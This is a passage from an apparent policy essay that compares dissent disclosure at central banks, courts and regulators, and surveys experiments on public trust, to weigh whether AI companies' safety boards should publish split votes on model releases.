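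In a monetary union, publishing votes could weaken members' independence. If the head of Italy's central bank voted publicly, Italian politicians and newspapers might demand votes that suited Italy, although members are supposed to consider the whole euro area. Gersbach and Hahn's model of a shared central bank rests on a similar concern. A safety board would face this problem if investors, governments, rival companies or other outside interests each chose some of its members and could replace those who disappointed them.

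The ECB keeps its votes secret, yet El-Shagi and Jung call it "very predictable" and note that the president's opening statement at press conferences helps outsiders anticipate the next decision. Publishing votes is therefore only one way to tell people what to expect, and a central bank can do without it. But the public can't learn from a president's statement how many members disagreed with it.

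### Names in Sweden, a count in Australia

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has gone furthest toward disclosure. Its minutes attach members' names to their arguments as well as their votes, so readers can follow how each member's thinking changes from meeting to meeting. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2014), cited by El-Shagi and Jung, found that dissents at the Riksbank and the Bank of England help predict how individual members will vote later. Naming members doesn't seem to determine how often they dissent, since the Bank of England's committee also publishes names and split three times as often as the Riksbank's.

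Australia chose a middle course. A 2023 review of the Reserve Bank of Australia recommended publishing votes without names. According to The Star's *RBA leans towards publishing policy votes* (2025), the bank was inclined in June 2025 to do this only when members did not reach consensus. In July its board decided to publish the count after every meeting. The two rules differ little in practice, because if the bank had published only split votes, outsiders could have taken silence to mean a unanimous vote.

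The Reserve Bank of Australia's first published vote count, on 8 July 2025, was 6–3 for leaving the rate at 3.85%. The count was useful because financial markets had almost fully expected a cut. The Adviser's *RBA voting split 'not about direction but timing' says RBA governor* (2025) reported that the governor, Michele Bullock, said members had disagreed about timing, not direction. The bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) later gave both sides' reasons, again without names. The majority wanted to wait for confirmation that inflation was returning to target, while the minority put more weight on slow growth at home and abroad.

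When only the count is published, it is fairly hard to tell which three of nine members dissented. But under the government's agreement with the bank, each member is expected to make at least one speech or other public appearance a year, according to the Australian Treasury's *RBA Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy and Statement of Expectations* (2025). Attentive listeners may be able to guess from these how each member voted. Safety board members who give talks or post their opinions online would be just as easy to identify.

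Gradwohl's model predicts that people vote less sincerely when outsiders see a count without names. Australia's record is too short to test this. A longer record might not help much, because researchers would need to know how each member voted and what that member really thought.

### Many voices at once

Issing's other worry, that disagreement confuses people, has some support. El-Shagi and Jung summarise a 2006 study by Ehrmann and Fratzscher, which found that decisions by the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed became less predictable when members communicated diverging views. But the disagreement may not have been the cause. Members probably disagree most when the right decision is unclear, and outsiders would find such decisions hard to predict even if members kept quiet.

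Some of the confusion comes from how members disagree in public. Before 2015, MPC members could not explain their votes until the minutes were published, and then had about ten days before the quiet period ahead of the next meeting. Warsh complained of the resulting "blizzard" of speeches and articles. The Bank now publishes members' explanations together, next to the decision. Introducing the signed paragraphs in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (2025), Bailey said that he and his colleagues were there to speak for the collective decision and not for their own paragraphs. An AI developer could separate members' views from the board's decision in the same way, because customers need one clear statement of which safeguards apply.

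Supporters of publication reply that audiences learn to interpret members' differing views, and the market studies suggest that traders did. Six days after the first signed paragraphs appeared, the Bank met a group of market participants, who agreed that the paragraphs had made members' different perspectives clearer, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025). The participants may have been reluctant to criticise the Bank at its own meeting, and they read central bank minutes as part of their job. Households don't have that experience. A customer or journalist reading about a safety board's first split vote wouldn't have it either, and would have no 28-year record of earlier votes to compare it with.

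## What courts gain and lose by publishing dissenting opinions

Some courts allow fuller published dissents than any central bank does, while others forbid judges to reveal that they disagreed. A US Supreme Court justice who disagrees with a ruling can publish a signed opinion that is as long as the ruling, whereas members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each explain their vote in a paragraph.

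| Court | What the public sees | Judges' terms |
|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Named votes and signed dissents | Life |
| European Court of Human Rights | Named votes and signed separate opinions | Nine years, not renewable since 2010 |
| Germany's Federal Constitutional Court | Signed separate opinions if a judge wants to write one, and a tally if the court decides to give it | Twelve years, not renewable |
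| Court of Justice of the European Union | A single judgment, with no votes | Six years, renewable |

American justices dissent by custom, and until the 1940s they usually kept their disagreements to themselves. Charles Evans Hughes, later chief justice, gave the classic defence of the custom in 1928, when he wrote that a dissent appeals to "the intelligence of a future day", when another court may correct the error.

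The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states. Its founding treaty requires it to give reasons for its judgments. When the judges are not unanimous, the treaty also entitles any of them to add their own opinion.

Germany's constitutional judges had to keep their disagreements secret until a law of December 1970 allowed them to publish dissents. The court had already revealed a disagreement in 1966, when it split 4–4 over a police raid on the magazine *Der Spiegel* and printed both sides' reasoning without names. Supporters of the change argued that openness would strengthen each judge's sense of responsibility and help the law develop. The 1970 law also gave all the judges a single twelve-year term, so they could publish a dissent without worrying about re-election.

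The EU's Court of Justice interprets its statute, which makes deliberations secret, as forbidding it to publish even a vote count. The European Court of Human Rights has a similar secrecy rule and publishes votes anyway. A better explanation for the EU court's secrecy is that governments can reappoint or replace its judges when their terms end. When the founding states negotiated the court's rules in 1951, a Belgian delegate warned that renewable terms would leave judges dependent on ministers' goodwill. The Dutch suggested allowing dissents, but the other delegations refused.

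According to Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the statute, the negotiators created the post of advocate general partly to make up for the ban. An advocate general studies the case and publishes a signed opinion before the judges decide, and they can reject it. A safety board could copy this by having one official publish an independent assessment of a model before the board meets. Outsiders could then see whether the board followed the advice, without any member having to reveal a vote.

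### Why judges who disagree often keep quiet

Like Supreme Court justices, judges on the US federal appeals courts hold office for life and may publish dissents, but they seldom do. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) reports dissents in 62% of Supreme Court cases, compared with 7.8% of a sample of 1,025 published appeals court decisions.

Some of that difference arises because nine justices hear a Supreme Court case and usually only three judges hear an appeal. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of favouring the same side, a panel of three will split in 63% of cases (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³) and a panel of nine in 96%. If every split led to a dissent, the Supreme Court's dissent rate would be about one and a half times that of the appeals courts, but it is eight times as high.

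On these assumptions, a disagreement leads to a published dissent about 65% of the time in the Supreme Court and 12% of the time in the appeals courts. The appeals courts' cases are often easier, so the comparison may be unfair. But even if each appeals judge had a 90% chance of favouring the same side, their figure would rise only to 29%.

Epstein, Landes and Posner (a former appeals judge) call judges' reluctance to dissent "dissent aversion". Dissents are optional and take time to write. They also make work for the judge who wrote the majority opinion, who may resent the criticism and be less willing to support the dissenter in a later case. In return, the dissenter usually gains little influence over the law.

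The evidence is strongest that dissents take time judges may not have. Epstein and colleagues compared courts between 1990 and 2006 and found that those with a 10% heavier caseload per judge had about 7% fewer dissents. Members of a safety board might likewise have the right to publish a dissent but not use it if they received the test results two days before the decision and had another release to review the next week.

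The evidence that dissent damages working relations is more mixed. Courts with more judges had more dissents, which fits the idea that judges are more careful not to annoy colleagues they sit with often. Dissents also fell, from 3.6% to 1.7% of cases, when Congress divided one large appeals court in two in the early 1980s. But Epstein and colleagues traced that fall to rising caseloads and found no clear effect from the number of judges. Supreme Court justices sit together in every case and dissent often, but the periods when they got on badly don't match the periods when they dissented most.

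A low dissent rate can hide much disagreement. Epstein and colleagues imagine an appeals court with five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones. Judges from different parties disagree in 40% of the cases they hear together, but a judge outnumbered by the other party dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements. The public would see a dissent in about 8% of all cases, which is close to the real rate. If outnumbered judges always dissented, the rate would be 32%. The published record would look much the same if real judges hid three out of four disagreements, though the example doesn't prove that they do.

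Even on the Supreme Court, justices sometimes change their votes before a ruling is published. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms in which at least one justice switched sides between the private vote and the published ruling in 36.6% of cases. Most of those who switched joined the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had begun in the minority, and moved the other way in only 3.3%. Some of these justices may have changed their minds after reading a good draft, and others may have decided that the case wasn't worth a fight, but we can't tell which from the votes alone.

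### Does a dissent improve the decision it attacks?

Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought a dissent could improve the majority opinion. In 1996 she wrote the Supreme Court's opinion requiring the Virginia Military Institute to admit women, and Antonin Scalia gave her an early draft of his dissent. She later recalled that the draft had ruined her weekend but made her opinion much better.

Majority opinions change when someone dissents. In the appeals courts they averaged 4,733 words with a dissent and 3,354 without, a difference of 41%. Difficult cases might produce both long opinions and dissents, but a gap of about 1,380 words remained after Epstein and colleagues allowed for the subject, the court's caseload and whether the court overturned the earlier ruling. In the Supreme Court, majority opinions were about 1,000 words longer when there was a single dissent and they mentioned it. When they did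 not mention it, the difference was small and could have been chance. This suggests that majorities use most of the extra words to answer the dissenter's objections.

Epstein and colleagues treat the additional length as a burden on the majority, while Ginsburg would have counted it as a benefit. Word counts can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure the quality of the majority's answers to the dissent. A company that had to answer a published dissent would presumably write a longer safety report. The report would be more useful if the company ran a test the dissenters said was missing than if it only explained at length why the test was unnecessary.

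The right to dissent may also change decisions even when no one dissents. A judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts can threaten to say so in public, and the others may narrow their ruling or change sides to prevent it. Earlier research found that panels with judges appointed by presidents of both parties decide politically controversial cases differently from panels whose judges were all appointed by presidents of the same party. Epstein and colleagues think dissent aversion explains much of the difference. The two judges in the majority may not care enough about a case to put up with a dissent, so they give way to the third judge, who cares more.

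The threat of a published dissent could work well on a safety board. A member might agree to drop her dissent if the company tested the model for another week. The public would see a unanimous decision, and her right to publish would have improved it. But a member could win the same concession over a minor risk just because she felt strongly about it.

### A dissent that prevailed after 39 years

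In the 1920s, federal agents tapped the telephone lines of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large alcohol-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. They listened for nearly five months without a warrant. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in 1928 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the agents had not carried out a search, because they had not entered a home or office or taken anything.

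The four dissenters gave different reasons. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, and Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the government should not benefit from its agents' crimes. Louis Brandeis argued that the amendment had to protect people against new ways of invading their privacy as well as old ones. He predicted that the government might one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them from a drawer.

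In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court ruled 7–1 that agents had needed a warrant to record calls from outside a public telephone booth, and it abandoned the idea that a search requires physical entry. Brandeis had died 26 years earlier, but because his 1928 dissent was published, later judges had a principle to adopt as well as a record that the question had been close.

The story shows that a written dissent can preserve a good argument, but it doesn't prove that the dissent caused the change. By 1967 eavesdropping equipment was far more common, Congress had restricted wiretapping by law, and none of the 1928 justices remained on the Court. The Court might have reached the same result if Brandeis had not published his dissent.

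People also tell this story because Brandeis won. Hugo Black dissented alone in *Katz*, arguing that listening to a conversation is not a search. The Court has not returned to his view, and few people outside law schools have heard of it. Judging the value of dissents by the famous ones leaves out dissents like Black's.

Epstein and colleagues looked at a better sample, 206 Supreme Court cases from three terms (1963, 1980 and 1990) in which one justice wrote a dissenting opinion. The Court never cited 175 of those dissents in later cases. On average, later Supreme Court opinions cited the majority opinion 7.8 times and the dissent 0.24 times, a ratio of 32 to 1. Even the cited dissents may not have persuaded anyone, because a judge can cite an opinion to reject it.

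But citation counts don't measure a dissent's influence outside the courts. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a tyre factory, had waited too long to sue over unequal pay. In her dissent, Ginsburg urged Congress to change the law. Congress did so in January 2009, less than two years later, though here too other things had changed, including the president.

A dissent can also alert a higher court. The Supreme Court chooses which appeals to hear, and Epstein and colleagues found that it accepted 1.7% of petitions when the appeals judges had been unanimous and 9.0% when one had dissented. They did not adjust for other things that attract the justices' attention, such as conflicting rulings in different parts of the country, but they note similar results in studies that did.

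This quicker route is more relevant to AI developers, whose models may be obsolete within a year. OpenAI's board of directors can overturn a release decision, but it can't examine every decision closely. A dissent from the company's Safety Advisory Group could show the directors which ones to examine. The dissent would need to reach them quickly, but it wouldn't have to be public.

### Authority and certainty

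The American judge Learned Hand complained that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority largely depends. Chief Justice Earl Warren seems to have had a similar worry in 1954, when he worked to get all nine justices behind *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against racial segregation in public schools. He succeeded, but many southern states still resisted for years. Resistance might have been worse after a 6–3 ruling, so we can't judge from one case whether unanimity helped. Experiments in which people read about divided and unanimous rulings test the claim more directly.

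Critics also say that dissents make the law less certain. A dissent may encourage the losing side to try again. Epstein and colleagues point out that dissenters sometimes exaggerate how far a ruling reaches to emphasise the harm it will do, and lawyers may then quote the exaggeration. A safety board member could mislead customers in the same way by writing in a dissent that the company had "abandoned" biological safeguards when it had loosened one filter.

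However, some of the uncertainty exists whether or not the judges publish their disagreement. After a 5–4 ruling, one justice's retirement can change the law, and people who have to plan around the ruling are better off knowing that. Similarly, the winner of a divided appeal has less reason to feel secure, because the Supreme Court reviews such cases at a higher rate and may be about to correct a mistake.

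### The judicial trilemma

Signed opinions let outsiders hold each judge responsible for his or her reasoning. They also let a government check whether the judge it appointed has been useful to it. In 2017 the American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack called this conflict a "judicial trilemma". The designers of an international court may want judges who are independent, who are accountable to the governments that appoint them, and whose votes the public can see. Dunoff and Pollack argue that a court can have at most two of these in full.

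The argument is that a judge who wants another term has a reason to vote the way governments would like if they can see her votes and also decide whether she stays. The court's designers can protect her independence by hiding her vote, but then the public can't see what she did. They can instead make her term non-renewable, but then governments can't hold her to account by refusing her another term.

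| Court | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice: renewable terms, secret votes | Independence and accountability | Visible votes |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010: single terms, public votes | Independence and visible votes | Accountability through reappointment |
| International Court of Justice: renewable terms, public votes | Accountability and visible votes | Some independence |

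Dunoff and Pollack claim only that the design in the last row creates a standing threat, not that every judge there gives in to pressure. They relied partly on interviews with 19 current and former judges, who were not a representative sample. De Búrca (2017), in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, describes a reply by Gleider Hernández, who thought the triangle should have a fourth corner for the collective authority of the court. Protecting that authority, which is close to Hand's concern, would give a court a reason to hide divisions even if its judges served for life.

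The European Court of Human Rights allows a fairly direct test of the trilemma. Each member state has one judge on the court, who always sits in cases against that state, so a government can easily see whether its judge supported it. Before 2010, judges could seek another term. In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Voeten (2008) used the court's published dissents from this period to look for bias. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments, as the trilemma predicts. But he found no systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, and judges from former socialist countries were more likely than others to rule against their own governments. Reappointment was one of several influences on how judges voted, and it did not overwhelm the others.

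In 2010 the court's member states made the terms non-renewable, including for judges already serving, so researchers could see whether the same people behaved differently once they could not be reappointed. Judges became significantly less likely to side with their own states, according to a study by Øyvind Stiansen cited in Hermansen and Naurin's *Shaping the Bench* (2023). Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, also found that judges wrote more separate opinions after the change, and that more of these criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it. This is the best evidence for the trilemma, because votes were already public and the main thing that changed was the chance of reappointment.

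The EU's Court of Justice, where votes are secret, is harder to reconcile with the theory that secrecy protects judges from the governments that reappoint them. Hermansen and Naurin examined all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a judge could have been reappointed, and found that judges were less likely to keep their seats if the politics of their country's government had changed since their appointment. A new government could guess a judge's views from the politics of the government that had appointed her, without knowing how she had voted.

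This limits how much protection secrecy can provide. A chief executive who wanted a more compliant safety board could replace the members known for caution without ever seeing a vote. That limit doesn't refute the trilemma, though. Secrecy may still prevent a government from punishing a particular vote, and a judge who can't influence whether she keeps her seat has no reason to bend her rulings.

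Governments can also punish judges whose individual opinions are anonymous. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a Korean member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, because it objected to rulings by panels on which he had sat. The body kept individual opinions anonymous, but it was publicly known which members had heard each case.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a weaker position than any of these courts. EU governments are not in the room when the judges vote, but OpenAI's leadership, which decides each year whether to reappoint the group's members, can probably learn who objected. This arrangement keeps members accountable to the leadership but gives them little independence and hides their views from the public. It therefore achieves only one of the trilemma's three goals, when it could achieve two. Publishing members' votes without changing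 their terms would add transparency. A single, longer term would do more for independence, as the German reform and the European Court of Human Rights suggest, though a member who was also an employee would still depend on the company for her salary and promotions.

Secrecy also makes a court harder to study. *Ideology and Agenda Setting on the Court of Justice of European Union* (2025) explains that researchers have struggled to establish whether governments influence that court's direction through appointments, because it issues its judgments collectively, without showing how each judge voted. The European Court of Human Rights publishes its judges' votes, which allowed outsiders to detect the bias and then see it shrink.

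### Judges with secure jobs and no clear results

Appeals judges in the United States have about as much job security as anyone can have, yet most of their disagreements may go unpublished. Job security removes one reason to stay silent, but writing a dissent still takes time and irritates colleagues. Members of a safety board would have the same reasons to keep quiet, as well as a job to protect, so a rule that only permitted dissent might produce very few dissents.

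Judges also have to explain their decisions, which gives a dissenter reasoning to answer. Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble majority opinions in this respect, so a dissenting board member could identify the step in the argument that she rejects. If a board published only its conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient, a dissenter would have to explain the case for release before arguing against it, and readers couldn't be sure she had described it fairly.

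The largest difference between courts and safety boards is that later events can test the predictions in a board member's dissent. Nothing that happened between 1928 and 1967 proved that Brandeis had read the Fourth Amendment correctly. Later judges agreed with him, but judges with other views might not have. Court records can therefore show how often dissents prevailed, but not how often dissenters were right. If a safety board member writes that attackers will break a model's safeguards within a month, and the company releases the model, people will soon know whether the prediction was correct. After a few years, outsiders could count how many of the board's published warnings had come true.

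## How published disagreement affects public trust

Judges such as Learned Hand and Earl Warren worried that visible disagreement would weaken a court's authority, but they had no way to measure the damage. Political scientists have since tried, mostly by inventing Supreme Court rulings, telling some people that the judges were unanimous and others that they were divided, and comparing reactions. Their results conflict, partly because "trust" can mean several things.

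Suppose a company announces that it is releasing an AI model after a 3–2 vote of its safety board. A reader may agree with the decision, or disagree but not want it overturned. She may also trust the company to judge the next model well. A survey can measure all three attitudes, but it can't show whether the company deserves her trust, which depends on how often its decisions turn out to be right. A skilful announcement could increase her trust without making the company any safer.

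### Invented rulings in the United States

Critics of dissent can cite *Courting the Public*, a 2009 study by James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott. They gave politics students at the University of California, Davis, mock newspaper articles about rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. Unanimous rulings won more support than divided ones on all three subjects. However, each article also reported whether the court had followed or overturned its own precedent, so the students may have been reacting to the combination. Later researchers disagree about whom unanimity persuaded. One says it persuaded only students who already favoured the outcome, and another says it also persuaded opponents.

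Salamone (2011), in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, tried to isolate the effect of the vote. He surveyed 600 people across the United States about rulings on same-sex unions, on employers reading text messages on company phones, and on whether people in a contract dispute must try mediation before suing. Some people learned nothing about the vote, while others read that it was 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4. Salamone asked whether they agreed with the ruling and, if not, whether they accepted it as final or wanted someone to challenge it.

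After Salamone adjusted for differences between the groups, the vote had no clear effect on agreement with any ruling. It affected acceptance only among people who had opposed the outcome beforehand. The table compares these opponents with others who learned nothing about the vote. In each cell, the first figure is the raw difference in acceptance, in percentage points, and the second is the difference after he reweighted the groups to make them more alike in age, politics, regard for the court and other respects.

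| Ruling | 9–0 | 8–1 | 5–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions | +2, then +1 | −3, then +4 | +3, then +1 |
| Employees' text messages | +9, then +6 | +14, then +30 | +14, then +30 |
| Contract disputes | +17, then +22 | +18, then +26 | +9, then +16 |

Salamone argues that the effect depends on how much people care about the issue. Most people had firm views about same-sex unions, and no vote could shift them. Few had firm views about contract disputes, so people deferred to a nearly unanimous court. About half held strong views about text messages, and in that case a dissent showed the losing side that a judge had taken its arguments seriously. He published the same conclusions in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014).

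The explanation is plausible, but the 30-point effect is hard to believe. Before the adjustment it was only 14 points, which chance could explain. With about 60 people in each group of opponents, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 points or more. Significant effects found in studies this small are often overestimates. In the raw figures, a 9–0 vote on text messages gained 9 points, not much less than the 14 for a 5–4 vote.

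Salamone ran a similar experiment with federal appeals courts, describing each ruling as unanimous or 2–1, and found no sign that the vote mattered. He concludes that the effect may be specific to the Supreme Court. Most people have never heard of any company's safety board, so they may take as little notice of its votes as participants took of the appeals courts' votes.

### A similar test in Norway

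Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, surveyed 1,085 people in Norway in late 2016. He told them that five Supreme Court justices usually decide a case, then had them read about three imaginary rulings. One decided whether children could stay in Norway if the state deported their parents, who were living there illegally. The others concerned messages on work phones and quarrels between neighbours. Bentsen described each ruling as unanimous or as a 3–2 decision, or did not mention the vote.

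People were 9% more likely to accept the asylum ruling if they read that the vote was 3–2 than if they read nothing about the vote. Reading that the vote was unanimous raised acceptance by 5%, but that could have been chance. Neither kind of vote made a clear difference to whether people accepted the other two rulings.

The 9% and 5% figures both come from comparisons with people who knew nothing about the vote, and chance could easily produce the gap between them, so they don't show that people prefer divided courts. Bentsen also made six such comparisons, two for each ruling. Even if votes never mattered, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one of the six would look significant.

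His results are better evidence that split votes do little harm. Judging by the margins of error, a 3–2 vote is unlikely to have lowered acceptance of any of the three rulings by more than about four percentage points.

People's existing opinions mattered far more than the vote. Among those who read nothing about the vote, acceptance was 53% to 68% lower if they had opposed the outcome beforehand. Opponents of the asylum ruling were much more willing to accept it if they already thought highly of the court. Norway's Supreme Court has published its judges' individual opinions since 1863, and Norwegians trust their legal system. A company without that trust can't assume its first split vote would do as little harm.

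The studies in the two countries also measured "acceptance" differently. Salamone asked whether anyone should challenge the ruling. Bentsen thought Norwegians wouldn't expect a Supreme Court ruling to be open to challenge, so he asked how acceptable they found it, which is closer to asking whether they agreed. Neither study tested whether a split vote changes trust in the court itself, because both measured it only before people read about the rulings.

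Evidence from real rulings is harder to interpret. In 1987 Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions and found that unanimity made no significant difference, but only two of those decisions were unanimous. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) uses three experiments based on real Supreme Court rulings and, as its title indicates, questions how far unanimity can protect a court's legitimacy.

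### When a split reassures people who lost

Psychologists have long argued that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the process was fair. A published dissent can be a sign of fairness because it shows that someone with a vote shared the losing side's view. Someone who wanted an AI company to hold a model back might be less angry about the release if they knew that two board members had argued for waiting.

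It is much harder to predict when this will happen. Salamone found that dissent reassured people on a moderately controversial subject and had no effect on a highly controversial one. In Norway, dissent had a clear effect only for the most controversial ruling. Bentsen suggests that people who are divided over an issue may expect judges to be divided too, or that asylum was less of a "hot-button" subject than same-sex unions or abortion in the United States. Either explanation could be right, but the theory gives a company little guidance if researchers can change how controversial they consider a subject after seeing the results.

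On Salamone's account, a typical AI release would be more like the contract dispute. Most customers have no strong opinion about whether a particular model is ready, so a large majority of experts would tend to persuade them more than a 3–2 vote would. Critics of the company, such as a biologist who has spent months warning about the model, might react like the opponents in the text-message case and find the split vote reassuring.

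People's reactions may also depend on what they think the disagreement was about. In experiments in Norway and Portugal, described in *Beyond the Myth of Legality?*, Magalhães, Skiple and colleagues found that people thought courts less fair after reading that the judges were partisan. An earlier American experiment, by James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence, described a decision about disputed ballots from the 2000 presidential election as split along party lines. It found little effect on acceptance of the decision, though participants' memories of the real dispute may have outweighed the description they read. For a safety board, these studies suggest that "two members thought the testing was too short" might damage trust less than "the research staff voted against the product staff", even if both were true of the same vote.

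Reassurance from published dissents isn't always good. Suppose a company's board splits 3–2 on every risky release, the same two members always lose, and the company never changes anything in response. Critics might feel heard even though their objections made no model safer.

### Giving reasons without showing the argument

A company might get some of the same benefit without revealing any disagreement. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) studied how people react to decisions that affect their everyday lives. People were more willing to accept the process when they could see the reasoning behind a decision, but they didn't need to see the discussion. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could gain significant legitimacy by carefully explaining their decisions afterward. Full openness did better only if the discussion was close to an ideal of respectful, rational argument.

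That condition is hard for a safety board to meet. Members meeting a few days before a launch may interrupt each other, repeat themselves or lose their tempers, and a transcript would show all of it. An edited dissent with a reply from the majority could come much closer to meeting the condition. But editing would also make the meeting look more thoughtful than it was, so people's greater trust would rest partly on a false impression.

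The researchers' later article, *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, used imaginary decisions in schools. It found that transparency can generate legitimacy but called the idea of a simple positive relationship naive. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that transparency works less well when a decision involves trade-offs over life and death or human well-being, which applies directly to AI safety. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) reports that she based this argument on an experiment with more than 1,000 participants.

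A likely reason is that many people find it offensive to weigh lives against money or convenience at all. If a safety board's majority wrote that a small risk of helping a terrorist was worth taking because the model would speed up medical research, some readers would object to the comparison itself. Publishing the reasoning could then reduce trust in the company even if the reasoning was sound, though the public would still have learned something important about how the company makes decisions.

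### Error ranges and quarrelling experts

The public may react differently when experts admit they are unsure than when they disagree with each other. An error range around an estimate could suggest that the experts know the limits of their evidence, but if experts disagree, people may conclude that some of them must be wrong.

Any such difference would matter because a split vote and a probability can carry the same information. On the simplified board of five described earlier, a 3–2 vote for release means an 80% chance that the model is safe. But "Three members voted for release and two against" might alarm people more than "we estimate an 80% chance that the safeguards are sufficient", though either should worry them if the possible harm is severe. The company could publish each member's probability, which would show both the uncertainty and the disagreement. An average would be less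 alarming, but it could hide that one member was almost certain the model was dangerous.

The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent* applies the problem to all boards that claim authority from their expertise. Experts who can't convince each other will find it harder to convince outsiders, yet a board may need internal disagreement to find the right answer. A company that values the appearance of agreement could discourage the arguments that make its decisions trustworthy.

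The market studies of central banks' split votes tested whether the votes helped traders predict interest rates. A trader can profit from a dissent without trusting the bank any more or less, so these studies don't settle how ordinary people would react.

### What newspapers do with a split vote

Participants in the experiments read a neutral sentence about the vote, but most people would hear about a safety board's vote from journalists, who may report it only if members disagree. Salamone found that narrowly divided Supreme Court rulings were more likely to reach the front page of the *New York Times*, even after he allowed for other signs that a case was important. They also attracted more editorials criticising the majority.

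His example is *Kelo v. City of New London*, a 2005 ruling that let a city take people's homes for private development. The case had received little national attention before the court decided it 5–4. Afterwards, 15 of the 23 newspapers he examined ran editorials about it, and 13 of these opposed the majority. The average ruling attracted 2.4 editorials. The split can't explain all of the reaction, because losing one's home to a developer is alarming however the judges vote, but the wider pattern suggests that it contributed.

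If journalists treated safety boards the same way, the public would hear about the 3–2 votes but almost none of the 5–0 ones. People might conclude that the company's experts always disagreed, even if the company published every vote. The company could reduce this problem by putting its full voting record beside each new decision, so that a reporter could easily see whether a split was unusual.

### When trust should fall

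Opponents of publishing split votes usually argue that people will trust the company less, and supporters usually reply that less trust may be warranted. The simplified board shows what each side needs to prove.

An outsider who knows only that the majority voted for release should be 94% confident that the model is safe. Publishing the split should raise her confidence if the vote was 5–0 or 4–1 and lower it if the vote was 3–2. In the 3–2 case she was too confident before, so the drop is not an argument against publication. A company that kept the 3–2 vote secret to prevent the drop would be relying on trust it hadn't earned for that decision.

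However, her average confidence across all the board's decisions should stay at 94%, because the increases after lopsided votes balance the larger falls after close ones. So if average trust falls after a company starts publishing every vote, researchers can infer that people either trusted the board too much before or are now overreacting to splits.

People who overreact to published split votes could end up worse informed than if the votes had stayed secret. When votes are secret, the outsider's confidence is wrong by about 7 percentage points on average: 6 too low for 5–0 votes, 4 too low for 4–1 votes and 14 too high for 3–2 votes. Suppose publication corrects her confidence in the 5–0 and 4–1 decisions, but she overreacts to the 3–2 votes. She is still better informed on average unless a 3–2 vote lowers her confidence below about 52%. If she treated such a vote as a coin toss, her confidence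 would be 50%, just below that threshold.

Publishing a 5–0 vote could raise public trust too much if all five members relied on the same flawed test report. Companies that worry about the public overreacting to split votes rarely mention this risk, and the excess trust would benefit them.

Mistaken distrust also does harm. A hospital might refuse a safer new model because of a 3–2 vote and keep using an older one that nobody had examined as carefully. This is a good reason to explain what the vote was about and how the alternatives compare, but a weaker reason to keep the vote secret, because hospitals that don't know about it can't ask whether the dissenters' concern applies to them.

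### An experiment on an AI release

Courts differ too much from AI companies for these studies to show how people would react to a split safety board. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write five versions of an announcement of a new model, all with the same description of its abilities and safeguards, and randomly give each participant one of them.

| Version | What the announcement adds |
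|---|---|
| No vote | Nothing about how the board decided |
| 5–0 | The board voted unanimously for release |
| 3–2 | The tally alone |
| 3–2 with reasons and a response | Two members thought the testing was too short, and the company replies |
| No vote, with reasons | An equally long explanation of the testing, with no mention of disagreement |

Explanations can raise acceptance by themselves, so without the last version, researchers might credit the published dissent with an improvement that any careful explanation would have produced.

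Participants would say whether they agreed with the release, whether they thought a regulator should stop it, and how much they trusted the company to judge its next model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two versions, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per version, or nearly 8,000 in total. The court studies used far fewer people, but a smaller experiment could easily miss an effect that matters to a company with millions of customers.

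The researchers should also test whether published reasons help people tell good decisions from bad ones. Half of those who read the dissent could read that the company ran the longer test and the safeguards held, and the other half only that it had "carefully considered" the objection. If both groups trusted the company equally, it would be getting credit for openness whether or not it had dealt with the problem.

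A further exercise could measure whether people trust a board the right amount. Participants would see the votes on 20 imaginary past releases and learn which models had later caused harm. They would then bet small sums on whether new releases would cause harm, after seeing only the votes. Because the researchers would have set the true odds, they could compare them with the odds implied by people's bets after a 3–2 vote. Repeating the exercise over several months would show whether people get better at reading split votes with practice.

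## Dissent in drug, nuclear and company oversight

When a company applies to sell a new medicine in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public on the hardest questions and explain their votes. Like a safety board, the committee must judge a technical risk from incomplete tests while a company waits to launch its product. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also publishes its members' votes and has a separate procedure for employees who think it is making a mistake. Company boards normally keep their disagreements private, but China and the United States each require some disclosure.

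### How an FDA committee votes

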